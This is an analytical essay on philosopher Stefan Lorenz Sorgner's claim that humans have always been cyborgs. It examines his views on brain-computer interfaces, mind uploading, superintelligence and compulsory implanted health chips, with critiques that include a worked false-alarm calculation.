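# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner on brain-computer interfaces and merging humans with machines

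## What Sorgner means by saying that humans have always been cyborgs

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (born 1973) is a German philosopher who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome. He is the founding editor of the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which started there in 2017, according to John Cabot University's *Philosophy Professor Stefan Sorgner Interviewed by Philosophy Now* (2021). His earlier work is largely about Friedrich Nietzsche and human dignity. His main books on technology are *On Transhumanism* (2020), *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2021), *Homo ex Machina* (2023, with Bernd Kleine-Gunk) and *Euro-Transhumanism* (2026), which Bristol University Press published on 28 May 2026.

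A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system into a computer, sends signals back, or does both. In FUTURES Podcast's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner* (2022), Sorgner gave an example that does both. The British engineer Kevin Warwick sat at Columbia University in New York, moved a robot hand in his laboratory in Britain by thinking about it, and felt the table that the hand touched. Sorgner wants to know whether such devices make people into something new, and he thinks they mostly don't.

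### Between transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present limits, because doing so makes a good life more likely. Sorgner traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1951. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter* (2026), he distinguishes four versions: Huxley's, Max More's "original" version, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's "classic" version, and his own. He argues that only the classic version contains a clear idea of human perfection.

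Critical posthumanists, who come from literary theory and continental philosophy, reject the division of humans into immaterial mind and material body, and the special rank that humans give themselves. Sorgner agrees with them on both points and with transhumanists about technology, and he calls the resulting position metahumanism. He thinks each camp goes too far on its own. Some transhumanists expect to upload their minds to computers within ten years, and some critical posthumanists think the earth would be better off without people. In a review of the book *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, Talovic (2021) quotes Sorgner's description of metahumanism as "non-utilitarian, non-utopian, and non-linear".

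Euro-transhumanism is Sorgner's recent name for his own transhumanism, which rejects utopias and the pursuit of immortality and overlaps heavily with metahumanism. The University of Siena's *Riassunto narrativo esteso* (2025), an Italian summary of one of his talks, lists twelve differences from classic transhumanism. They include social liberalism instead of libertarianism, a longer healthy life instead of an endless one, a preference for biological over digital technology, and doubt that superintelligence is near.

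These views all reflect Sorgner's hostility to utopias. Organisers in Wrocław once expected him to present a transhumanist utopia for Europe, but he told the FUTURES Podcast that a utopia is one of the worst things to aspire to. He argues that people who pursue an ideal state ask the living to give up their own wishes for a future that never arrives. As a German, he has the Third Reich in mind. He would rather ask what existing technologies can improve now, and past progress makes him hopeful. By his figures, life expectancy has doubled from 40 to 80 years in two centuries, and absolute poverty has fallen from over 90 per cent to 10. But unlike the transhumanist David Pearce, he does not expect suffering to end, and he calls his outlook "positive pessimism".

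Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, thinks transhumanists should keep the word "utopia", which he defines as an ideal that a society moves towards and never reaches. Sorgner answered him and other critics in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, part of an exchange that Trivent Publishing collected in 2024. Sorgner would not call such an ideal a utopia, because he reserves the term for a worldwide arrangement that promises happiness to everyone and so justifies any means of getting there. The disagreement seems to be about the word, and Danaher grants that he and Sorgner end up with similar societies.

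Sorgner's rejection of perfection leaves no fixed scale for "enhancement", so whether an implant or any other change is an upgrade depends on the person who has to live with it. In the same reply, he counts a smaller need for food and water as an enhancement and allows that deafness might be an advantage in some cultures.

### The thesis, premise by premise

Manfred Clynes coined "cyborg" in 1960 from "cybernetic organism", and most people now picture a body with machine parts. Sorgner instead bases his use of the word on its Greek root.

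1. "Cyber" comes from *kybernetes*, the helmsman of a ship. A cyborg is therefore "a governed, a steered organism", a line from the book that Stamati (2023), in *We have always been cyborgs*, another review under the book's title, quotes.
2. Whatever shapes an organism from outside steers it. The steering part can be mechanical or silicon-based but does not have to be.
3. Children come into the world without language. Their parents "upgrade" them with it, and the upgrading continues with mathematics, history and so on.
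4. Language is the basic requirement for reason, so people owe their reason to upbringing as well.
5. Humans have therefore been cyborgs for as long as they have been *Homo sapiens*, long before anyone built a machine.

Sorgner's argument depends on his claim about reason, not on the etymology of "cyborg", which is no evidence about humans. The word could be replaced with "creature formed by its upbringing" without changing the argument. He rejects the view, which he attributes to a line of thinkers from Plato and Cicero to Pico della Mirandola and Kant, that reason is an immaterial divine spark joined to the body. He explains reason through evolution and education instead. Genetic mutations made language possible (about 300,000 years ago, according to the University of Siena summary), and each generation has passed it on since. On this account, humans differ from other animals by degree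 and have no untouchable core for technology to violate. A dualist could still reply that an immaterial mind needs teaching too, because Sorgner's premises make the divine spark unnecessary as an explanation but do not show that it does not exist.

It is also unclear who steers the cyborg. *Kybernetes* means the person who steers, but Sorgner's cyborg is the thing steered. Stamati notices this and reads his cyborgs as both controlled and controlling. Schussler (2022), in a review also titled *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, describes the first *Homo sapiens* as the one steering. In Beranek's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner* (2023), humans steer themselves. Sorgner himself writes in the book that "our organism is directed by our educators". The ambiguity matters for a device with a manufacturer, but it does little harm in the case of language, because the pupil eventually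 takes over from the teacher.

### From schooling to implants

Sorgner uses the thesis to argue that new technologies continue what parents and teachers have always done. He points out that parents have a legal duty to enhance their children: they must send them to school, and a state can take the children away if they refuse. A genetic modification that added 10 or 20 points to a child's mathematical IQ would serve a goal that schools also pursue. Sorgner sees no reason why a goal that is good when a teacher pursues it should become bad when a geneticist does, and so "the question is just one of reliability and the side effects". In the FUTURES Podcast interview, he applies this argument to BCIs as well as genes. Because some education amounts to child abuse, the parallel also gives him grounds to condemn some modifications as abuse.

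In the book he develops the comparison mainly for genes. Blackford's *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy* quotes the passage in which Sorgner counts the genetic modification of one's offspring as part of educational freedom, because it and traditional parental education are "structurally analogous procedures". In both, parents decide for a child too young to decide, whereas an adult who buys a BCI decides for themselves. Beranek nonetheless treats implants such as those of Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, as simply the next step in the same history, after language, schooling and vaccination. She adds Sorgner's qualification that the human capacity to guide evolution has now become exponential, so even on his account the new tools are much more powerful than the old ones.

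A shared goal is weak evidence that two methods are equally acceptable. A coach and a bribed referee may both want the same team to win, but the referee is cheating. People judge methods by more than their effectiveness and side effects. If something goes into a body, for example, they will also want to know who controls it afterwards.

The technology writer Sacasas, whom Patheos quotes, has called talk of humans having always been cyborgs useless "because it gets us nowhere." He was answering Tarnoff and Weigel, but his complaint also applies to Sorgner's slogan, which doesn't help anyone judge a given device. Sorgner's wide definition does help him answer his main opponent, the person who thinks that technology inside the body offends against human nature. If shaping from outside produced human reason in the first place, then such shaping cannot be unnatural. This answers that one objection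 for all implants but doesn't justify any particular one, since a reckless implant would make its owner a cyborg just as a careful one would.

Blackford worries about stretched concepts too, though his example is Sorgner's use of "violence", which covers even telling parents that they acted wrongly. Sorgner replied that he does use the word broadly, but that this does no harm because he does not conclude that every violent act is immoral or should be illegal. The same defence would work for "cyborg", since a broad term is harmless as long as moral and legal judgements rest on other grounds.

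The claim that humans have always been cyborgs creates a problem for people who live with implants now. In *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, Fuller complains that Sorgner neglects such people, including Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that turns light waves into sound. Harbisson campaigns for "cyborg rights" as separate from human rights. Sorgner answers that such rights are central to his ethics, and that the concept of a person may have to expand to include smartphones and avatars. But if everyone is a cyborg, then cyborg rights belong to everyone, and the term no longer distinguishes someone like Harbisson, who needs protection for his antenna.

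### A child's language and an adult's implant

A two-year-old girl learns Italian from her parents, and a forty-year-old man has a BCI that its manufacturer can update or switch off remotely. If Sorgner's parallel holds, the two cases differ only in reliability and side effects.

The man seems better placed on consent, because he agreed to his operation and the girl never agreed to learn Italian. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement because autonomous people must be the sole authors of their way of life. Sorgner thinks nobody meets that standard, since somebody has steered every child. He adds that parents usually love their children and that their influence usually turns out better than chance. If that excuses the parents, an adult who chooses for himself should be an easy case, especially for a philosopher who thinks that each person's good is different.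 The difficulty is that the man consented to the device as it was on the day of the operation, and the company can later turn it into a different one by updating it.

Reversibility is less clear-cut. Habermas fears that genetic changes are permanent, whereas a grown child can reject an education. Schussler reports Sorgner's reply that education can leave dispositions no one can undo (he borrows Aristotle's term *hexis*), while doctors may be able to reverse a genetic change with siRNA, short strands of RNA that silence a gene. This would not fully reverse the change, because a silenced gene remains in the genome. Still, Sorgner is right about upbringing. The girl cannot unlearn Italian by deciding to, whereas a surgeon can probably remove the man's implant. But somebody else can also switch off the implant when the man doesn't want them to, which nobody can do to the girl's Italian.

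The parallel fails when a technology can be controlled from outside. *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion* (Umbrello, 2023) opens with a Colorado heatwave in the summer of 2022, when owners of smart thermostats found that they could not change the temperature in their own homes because the energy company Xcel had suspended their control during an energy emergency. These customers had opted into a rewards programme, so they had consented to something, but Xcel could not have done this to anyone with an old analogue thermostat. Umbrello concludes that Sorgner wrongly treats technologies as neutral tools, good or bad depending on their use, when designers build possibilities of control into them. He also cites Langdon Winner's account of how the planner Robert Moses had bridges on the Long Island parkways built too low for the buses that poorer, often black, New Yorkers depended on to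 reach the beaches.

Sorgner rejects the charge. He says that technologies are means but also alter who people are, and that their design influences their use. He denies only that a value built into a design must always prevail, since in the right cultural circumstances people can put a risky system to democratic use. He was defending public data collection when he wrote this, and he does not discuss the thermostats. Even so, his concession that design influences use causes trouble for his formula about schooling. An implant could work flawlessly and cause no injury, yet its owner would still depend on a company's decisions. If that dependence counts as a "side effect", the phrase includes the balance of power between maker and owner, and it no longer shows that implants and schooling are the same kind of thing.

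A defender of Sorgner could point out that outsiders control education too, since states write curricula and parents have more power over a two-year-old than any company has over a customer. This power is real, but it shrinks as the child grows, and the girl can eventually use her Italian to argue with those who hold it. The manufacturer keeps its power for as long as the man keeps the device, and that power gives it more influence over him the more he relies on the device.

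None of this counts against implants as such. An implant that only its owner can change, and that keeps working if the company fails, would be much closer to a language. Sorgner defends morphological freedom, which in Blackford's account of the book means that people may decide for themselves what form they take and may use technology to alter their own bodies. This principle distinguishes the two designs, because a company that rewrites a BCI without asking makes that choice for its customer.

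## Why he expects humans to join with machines and not be replaced by them

Sorgner expects living people to have more and more technology in and around them. He does not expect technology to replace them in the foreseeable future. That could happen if people copied their minds into computers and left their bodies behind, or if AI became so capable that it took over from people or destroyed them.

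It is partly an inference that Sorgner expects humans to join with machines. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, his latest statement, he does not mention BCIs or discuss whether humans will join with machines or lose out to them. He comes closest when he says that humans "have always incorporated technical elements", which restates his cyborg thesis. He was more explicit on the FUTURES Podcast in February 2022, where he described a Silicon Valley type of transhumanism in which algorithms overtake humans through "digital evolution itself", without humans connecting to computers. He called this extremely implausible. He predicted a "Cyborg Age" or perhaps a "Biological Age", in which people use digital technology to learn about bodies and biotechnology to change them. In 2026 he still expects the exciting breakthroughs to come from combining AI with biotechnology.

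### Silicon and carbon

Sorgner distinguishes silicon-based transhumanism, the hope that persons will continue as digital entities on computers, from carbon-based transhumanism, the enhancement of people who remain living bodies. In the 2022 interview he classes "us getting further connected to PCs" as silicon-based, as a step towards uploading, and BCIs as carbon-based, alongside gene editing. This looks odd, because a BCI connects a brain to a computer and its electrodes are often made of silicon.

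The split makes sense if it depends on what happens to the person and not on what the device is made of. Sorgner says that people will develop further "as embodied posthumans" and not as personalities on a hard drive. A man whose BCI connects him to a data centre all day is still a living body, so he falls on the carbon side. In the University of Siena summary, Sorgner prefers biological to digital technology, which, taken literally, would put BCIs on the side he favours less. The 2022 version is probably the better guide, because there he lists BCIs among the things people should prioritise.

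Sorgner complains that his memory is very bad and his hard drive's is very good, which suggests a harder case. Suppose a woman moves her memories to a drive a few at a time and consults them through a BCI. She stays on the carbon side of the line throughout, even when most of what she knows is stored in silicon. The line therefore doesn't measure how much of a person is machine, but staying on the carbon side does guarantee that there is still somebody whose life can go better, which is what Sorgner wants from technology.

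Other transhumanists want to become machines. Zoltan Istvan, a US presidential candidate, said in a 2016 interview in the German computing journal FIfF-Kommunikation that he would like to become one, and that some form of uploading might be possible within twenty years. In the same interview, Sorgner praised BCIs and AI for giving people new options and longer lives. He expected no significant change in how humans understand themselves unless uploading works, because "human beings have always been engineered". Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, think that implants for enhancing cognition already raise fundamental questions about selfhood. Sorgner's view fits the implants that exist now better than the ones Gordon and Seth discuss.

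### What passed through Warwick's arm

Sorgner's main example of a human joined to a machine is Kevin Warwick's robot hand. In the podcast transcript, the interface is connected to Warwick's heart, which must be a slip or a mishearing. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes testing a microelectrode array in the median nerve of the left arm. Surgeons in Oxford placed the 100 electrodes just below his wrist, where they stayed for 96 days in 2002 (Warwick, *Upgrading Humans via Implants*). Warwick (2007) explained that an arm nerve was a little safer than his brain for an experiment. *Pacemakers for the Brain* (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, 2026) defines a BCI as a connection to the brain or spinal cord, so Warwick's implant is a borderline case by that definition.

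Warwick also made the movement himself rather than only thinking about it. In a talk that BCS, the British professional body for computing, put online, he says that he opened and closed his own hand in New York and the robot hand in Reading copied it. The electrodes picked up commands already on their way to his muscles.

Warwick also received feedback from the robot hand. Its sensors measured force and slip, and the computer turned the readings into pulses in his nerve. He could feel these pulses but had to learn to interpret them, and he came to use them, blindfolded, to grip an object with the right force. His response improved considerably over the trial, which Warwick and colleagues took as a sign that he was learning to process the signals. He later wrote that his brain took several weeks to recognise them accurately.

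Sorgner concludes from the experiment that the gap between the organic and the non-organic may not be so big. This seems right for motor commands and pressure readings, and later work on amputees supports it. In *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, surgeons put two 100-electrode arrays into each participant's remaining arm nerves. The participants could then move a virtual hand and feel sensations from their missing hand.

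In an interview with Fortune Italia, probably from the winter of 2023–24, Sorgner gave another example, the Mia Hand, a myoelectric prosthesis controlled by the electrical activity of muscles. According to John Cabot University's *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner Featured on Fortune Italia*, he said that such limbs work well only if engineers find the correlation between digital data and organic impulses, and he called the transfer of data from body to computer the most important aspect. This is a fair description of the engineering problem, since a decoder has to learn which pattern of impulses goes with which intended movement and needs no other information about the person.

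### BCI trials in late 2026

In February 2022 Sorgner was "already curious" about what Neuralink would achieve. He had heard that human trials would start later that year, but the first human implant came in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles its recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who moves a cursor with his mind.

More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In late November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which it describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage trial that produces the main evidence for a licence to sell. LINK is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The device remains investigational and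 does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies of computer and robotic-arm control and of turning thoughts into words. A vision study is still to come, and so far the company has put its visual implant in a blind cat.

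The most striking results are in speech. Cassella (2026), in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, describes Casey Harrell, who can move almost no part of his body and talks through an experimental implant. In September Paradromics (2026), a Texan competitor of Neuralink, reported that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words and talked with her grandchildren on the phone. Its trial is an early feasibility study at three American medical centres, and since October the company has been able to recruit nationwide.

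ZDFheute's *Hirnchip verpflanzt* reports on Futrue, a German company whose founder, Clemens Fischer, talks of doing complex sums in one's head and learning whole languages in minutes. But in the test so far, doctors in Munich laid Futrue's chip on one woman's exposed brain for about 20 minutes during an operation and produced a tingling in her index finger.

These trials support Sorgner's view that living people can join with machines and benefit. They don't yet support the hope that a BCI will improve a healthy person's memory or intelligence. A device that moves a cursor or produces words greatly helps someone who has lost those abilities, but it gives a healthy person roughly what fingers and a voice already provide. Healthy people who want to work closely with AI in 2026 use phones and keyboards. Sorgner's broad sense of "cyborg" covers them too, so joining with machines in his sense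 doesn't require an implant.

Sorgner recommends BCIs because they make good lives more likely. Warwick, another enthusiast, told Scientific American that people without implants will be at a serious disadvantage in the future, but Sorgner doesn't present BCIs as a way for humans to keep up with machines. So his confidence that machines won't replace people has to come from his arguments about uploading and superintelligence.

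### The argument about uploading

Sorgner compares debates about mind uploading to medieval debates about how many angels fit on the point of a needle, which made sense to people who already believed in angels. In the 2022 interview, he argues that digital data are discrete, made up of ones and zeros, but nobody knows whether organisms are discrete or continuous. Uploading could work in principle if they are discrete, but if they are continuous, turning a person into digital data would lose something, possibly an important part of that person.

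He finds hints in physics for both answers. He says energy comes only in whole multiples of Planck's constant, so the constant could be the ones and zeros of the world. But he also notes that one cannot know exactly both the speed and the position of a particle, which he takes as a sign that energy is continuous and endlessly divisible.

Neither hint works as he uses it. Planck's constant, h, is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, which are not a unit of energy. Light of a given frequency ν carries energy in packets of size hν, but ν can take any value, so a packet can be any size. An electron bound in an atom has separate energy levels, whereas a free electron can have any energy. Quantum physics therefore contains both discrete and continuous quantities, and h is not a smallest unit out of which everything else is built. Under the uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position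 multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is never less than h/4π. This doesn't show that the world is endlessly divisible. If anything, it limits the detail that a copy would have to capture.

Sorgner is right that physics has not settled whether nature is fundamentally discrete, but the answer may not matter much for uploading. Sound is continuous for all practical purposes, and a compact disc stores it as 44,100 numbers per second for each channel. Samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to rebuild it exactly. Rounding each sample adds an error, but each extra binary digit halves it. Brains are noisy, and a detail much smaller than the noise is unlikely to make someone the person they are. So even if copying a continuous organism always loses something, the loss could be too small to matter.

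Sorgner himself gives a reason to think so when he says in the same interview that the body replaces all its cells every seven years while memory and personality carry on. He is wrong about the cells, since most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime. But brains do constantly replace their molecules and change their connections, and people survive this, so an upload doesn't need to be lossless either.

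His practical doubt is much stronger than the one about physics, and a comparison with BCIs shows why. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes four men with spinal cord injuries in a University of Pittsburgh trial. Each had two arrays of 88 or 96 channels in his motor cortex, for a total of at most 192. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so this is roughly two channels per billion neurons. Warwick's arm had even fewer connections. In *The Bionic Connection*, Selim and Drinkell (2002) counted 22 wires coming from his 100 electrodes.

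A few signals are enough to move a cursor because the decoder only has to estimate a direction and a speed. Many noisy channels together give a usable estimate, and the user watches the screen and corrects the cursor when it drifts. An upload would need every feature of the brain that matters to the personality, including those that store memories the person isn't using during the scan, and nobody knows which features those are. There would also be no user to notice and correct the errors. Even a thousandfold improvement in BCIs would leave them far short of what an upload needs. Sorgner draws the same distinction when he says that moving some information out of an organic body is very different from putting life and self-consciousness on a hard drive.

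He adds that even an uploaded mind could not be immortal, because it would not survive if the universe collapsed into a single point. This is true, but it probably wouldn't discourage someone who hopes to live a few million years longer. His better reason for setting uploading aside is that he doesn't want politicians to spend money on it that could reduce suffering now.

### Consciousness and superintelligence

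Sorgner thinks that digital entities won't be conscious any time soon, and in 2022 he ruled out self-conscious beings in cyberspace for the next hundred years. He also thinks that superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, is not near. His doubt about consciousness is a good reason not to want uploading, because an unconscious copy is no use to a person who hopes to survive. But it gives little support to his view of superintelligence, because an AI may be able to outperform people without being conscious.

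In the 2026 chapter, Sorgner defines strong AI as AI with all human capabilities, including consciousness, self-awareness, emotion and even athletic intelligence. He argues that computers are still a long way from this, because there isn't even digital life yet. Computer viruses have no metabolism, although Stephen Hawking thought they were alive. Computers also lack intentionality, by which Sorgner means something like having aims of one's own. He would start to see it in a self-driving car that decided to drive to the North Sea to enjoy the fresh air.

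Safety depends on what a system does and how well it does it, and Sorgner's definition of strong AI leaves both out. A self-driving car that heads for the North Sea because of a software fault would drown its passengers just as surely as one that chose to go there. An AI with no metabolism and no interest in sea air would fail his test for strong AI, but it could still do all the work of a research institute and leave the staff without jobs.

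The claim about consciousness is also open to doubt. Sorgner points out that all conscious beings are carbon-based and alive, but the same was true of all chess players until computers began to play in the twentieth century. Consciousness may well depend on life in a way that chess doesn't, but Sorgner needs an argument for this, and his other views make it hard to give one. He denies that the mind is immaterial, and he took Warwick's experiment as a sign that organic and non-organic matter are not so different. He concedes that digital consciousness "cannot be ruled out".

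He lists some dates to show how far off it is. Life appeared about a billion years after the earth formed, humans and great apes shared their last ancestors six million years ago, writing began around 3400 BCE, and the iPhone came out in 2007. But the gaps between these dates shrink, so an optimist about AI could use them to argue the opposite. He also says that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a self-fulfilling prophecy and not a law of nature. That is a fair reason not to treat it as inevitable, but the prediction will still come true for as long as companies keep acting on it.

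In the 2016 interview, Sorgner called the victory of Google's Go program over the Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol a big surprise, because people had not expected AI to be so far along. By late 2026 AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for generations, and they do much of the programming at the companies that build them. None of this required creating digital life. This progress doesn't prove that superintelligence will arrive soon, but it makes it hard to treat superintelligence as remote.

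### Nyholm's objection

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks Sorgner's optimism leads him to ignore or play down the dangers. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Nyholm starts from Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's argument that people need moral enhancement because evolution fitted their psychology to life in small groups, leaving them badly prepared for climate change and powerful technologies. Sorgner rejects moral enhancement because he thinks governments would have to force it on people. Nyholm shares this worry, but points out that people could still be unfit for the technologies they are building, even if moral enhancement is the wrong remedy. He adds that people tend to treat robots and AI as if they were human, overestimating them in some ways and underestimating them in others.

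Nyholm also argues that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, very simple by today's standards, falsely reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the report to his superiors, but he judged that it was a false alarm and broke protocol. If he had passed it on, they might have launched a retaliatory strike and started a nuclear war.

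Sorgner responded to Nyholm and other critics in person at a symposium in May 2021. His published views partly answer them. In 2016, before Nyholm wrote, he told FIfF-Kommunikation that technology makes human extinction more likely if "the wrong kind of human beings" use it, so he doesn't deny the risk altogether. He was hopeful because he thought that people had become more moral and more intelligent over time, and that well-educated computer scientists were therefore mostly decent. This doesn't address Petrov's case, where nobody had bad intentions, but the machine made a mistake and the rules required a decent man to act on it.

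In the 2026 chapter, Sorgner calls it "highly implausible" to regard AI as an existential risk, because he thinks this view implies that strong AI or superintelligence will emerge soon. Petrov's case is a counterexample to that implication. Sorgner also notes in the chapter that AI is becoming more important in armed conflict, and he defends Alexander Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, for wanting technology companies to help protect liberal democracies from authoritarian states. He does not discuss what happens when a system protecting these democracies raises a false alarm.

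## His case for chips and sensors inside the body

Sorgner's most detailed proposal for putting technology into people is to use sensors to monitor the body all the time, so that people can deal with a disease before they feel ill. It does not involve the brain. In *The Future of Digital Surveillance and Healthcare*, he described the system by email to Dinorah Delfin in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic.

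The sensors would measure levels such as blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure, and send the readings to other devices. If a reading started to change in a worrying way, the system would warn the person, who could act at once. Kelly, Campbell and colleagues (2020) define the Internet of Things as a system of connected wireless devices that collect, send and store data automatically. Sorgner's "Internet of Bodily Things" is a network of this kind made up of sensors in the body, and it would exchange data with the ordinary Internet of Things. Engineers usually call it the internet of bodies. The position paper *The Internet of Bodies* uses that term for devices on and around the body too, including smartwatches.

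Sorgner was already promoting such ideas in 2018, when a Taiwanese minister invited him to speak at a conference on smart cities, which run their services on data from networked devices. John Cabot University reports that he spoke there about the need for "upgraded humans" with bionic limbs, chips and sensors. In Schussler's summary of Sorgner's 2022 book, upgraded humans also need smart cities. The German magazine PM Magazin (2023) points out that nobody will build the infrastructure until people have chips, and nobody will want a chip until the infrastructure exists. A legal duty to have a chip would solve this problem, although Sorgner defends such a duty for other reasons.

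### The engine part

Sorgner models his case on predictive maintenance. Sensors in an aircraft show that an engine part will probably fail within six months, and mechanics replace it before it does. He thinks RFID chips, small tags that a nearby reader can identify by radio, will let doctors do the same for people. Bates (2015) had already written about predictive maintenance for people in *Predictive Health Care*, before Sorgner's interview.

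Blood pressure is Sorgner's best example. He told Fortune Italia that people who take pills for it are already practising predictive medicine, and he is right. A cheap cuff can detect high blood pressure years before a stroke, and the pills reduce the risk. He also hopes to catch cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's before they appear, but how much an early warning helps depends on the treatment that follows.

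Engines are easier to maintain than people. An engine part has a specification, and its manufacturer can run identical parts until they break. Replacing a sound part wastes some money, but treating a healthy person may injure them. People also vary a great deal, as Sorgner emphasises in his ethics. A permanent sensor would help doctors account for this variation, because software could compare each person with their own past instead of with an average. A yearly check-up provides far less data for that comparison.

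### A tooth, a passport and a virus

Sorgner gives three examples of what the technology can do, and he overstates all of them.

Sorgner told Delfin that researchers at Tufts University had built a tooth-mounted sensor that "tracks every bite", and he later told Fortune Italia that it analyses everything a person eats and can indicate health risks. The sensor that Tufts engineers presented in 2018 is two millimetres square and can detect glucose, salt and alcohol. Its middle layer absorbs these chemicals, which changes how the sensor responds to radio waves. This is useful for someone watching their sugar intake, but it falls far short of analysing everything they eat.

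He also said that people in Sweden could have a chip implanted in place of a passport. According to PM Magazin, Swedes use their chips to pay for train tickets and to sign in at some companies. Such a chip serves as a ticket or staff card and gives a doctor no information about its owner's health.

His boldest claim is that chips could detect HIV promptly and the coronavirus immediately. The European Parliament's *The Use of Chip Implants for Workers* lists three parts of an implantable RFID chip: a circuit that stores information, a power source, and an antenna. None of these is a sensor, so the chip can identify the person carrying it but cannot detect an infection.

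Engineers can add sensors to RFID tags, but a virus is much harder to measure than blood sugar. Sugar is plentiful, and the glucose monitors that many people with diabetes wear use an enzyme that reacts with it. HIV tests detect antibodies or parts of the virus, and even good ones miss an infection in its first days. The coronavirus multiplies mainly in the airways, so a chip in the hand would be in the wrong place to detect it. An implant could more easily record temperature and pulse, which might suggest an infection, but many other things cause a fever.

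Sorgner also praised the Chinese phone system that assigned people a traffic-light colour based on where they had been and whom they had met. Yellow meant seven days of isolation and red meant fourteen. He presented this as a step towards chips, since phones "would only have to be integrated into our bodies". But the Chinese system worked without implants. The European Group on Ethics, an advisory body to the EU, would allow such implants only where no less invasive method achieves the same legitimate goal, according to EDRi's *Recommended reading*. That test might allow an implanted glucose sensor but would rule out an implanted train ticket.

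### What happens when the chip is wrong

Suppose someone builds a chip that tests for an infection. It has 99% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm for 99 of every 100 infected people, and 99% specificity, so it stays silent for 99 of every 100 healthy ones. A million people have the chip, and 1,000 of them are infected.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
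| Healthy | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms are right, about 9%. Healthy people outnumber infected ones 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are infections.

Sorgner proposed that people whom the chips identify as infected should be "immediately detected, isolated and treated". With this chip, the authorities would isolate about ten healthy people for every infected one. But in a large epidemic, with 100,000 of the million infected, about 92% of alarms would be right. The alarms would therefore be least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when isolating a few people could do the most good.

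Permanent monitoring makes the problem worse, because each reading is another chance of a mistake. If the chip tested once a day, its errors were independent from day to day, and every alarm meant 14 days at home, about one healthy person in eight would be in isolation at any given time. In practice the errors would probably cluster in people with unusual bodies, who would spend a lot of time at home.

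Sorgner could reasonably reply that in April 2020 governments were confining whole populations, and that keeping 10,980 people at home is much better than keeping a million there. A second test that was as accurate as the chip, and whose errors were independent of the chip's, would leave about 980 infected people and 100 healthy ones in isolation, so 91% of those still isolated would be infected. It would therefore be reasonable to use an infection chip to tell people to get tested, but not to confine anyone for two weeks. His blood-sugar warnings would be reasonable too, since a false alarm need only lead to a visit to the doctor.

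The ten infected people whom the chip misses are also a problem for Sorgner's argument. He rejected voluntary contact-tracing apps partly because a couple of symptomless superspreaders who never signed up could cause a great many infections. His chip might miss the same people, and the lack of an alert would reassure them that they weren't infected.

### From vaccination to compulsory chips

Sorgner told Delfin that having a chip should become a legal obligation, as "a first step towards upgrading humans". He acknowledges the objection that any surgery harms the patient, so the law would be forcing people to accept bodily harm. He answers that compulsory vaccination already does this. In his view, the state may require a procedure if it is reliable, has no significant side effects and brings great advantages.

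He is right that a state can require people to accept a small bodily harm. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech rules on compulsory childhood vaccination. But the Czech authorities could only fine parents and keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school, not vaccinate anyone by force. The ruling is therefore a precedent for fining people who refuse a chip, but not for implanting one by force.

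The usual reason for making vaccination compulsory is that infected people infect others, but Sorgner's conditions leave this out, and he mentions longer lives instead. If great advantages to the person were enough, the state could also require everyone to take a daily walk. The omission matters because his chips differ in whom they protect. A chip that replaces a train ticket protects nobody, and a blood-pressure sensor mainly protects the person who has it. The comparison with vaccination would fit a chip that detected infections, because it would protect other people, but nobody has built one.

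Vaccines also go through large trials before a state requires them, whereas no trial has shown that people with Sorgner's system of sensors live longer. And a vaccine leaves no device in the body. Clubbs Coldron and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing consumer law and policy in a society of cyborgs*, argue that connected devices under the skin, which others can control remotely, increase people's abilities but make them vulnerable in new ways. PM Magazin notes that people leave broken chips in because removing them is too much trouble.

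In 2021 Sorgner told Q Magazine, in *70 Years of Transumanism*, that vaccines are the best example of an enhancement because they give people a new capacity rather than curing them. He noted that some companies and hospitals already required them, for instance for booking a flight, and he expected this to make people more open to other enhancements. But an airline's requirement, unlike a legal duty, applies only to people who choose to fly. Employers could not make implants compulsory unless the law changed, and legislators were a long way from changing it, according to the employment lawyer Julia Wilson in Konica Minolta's *More freedom through Big Brother*.

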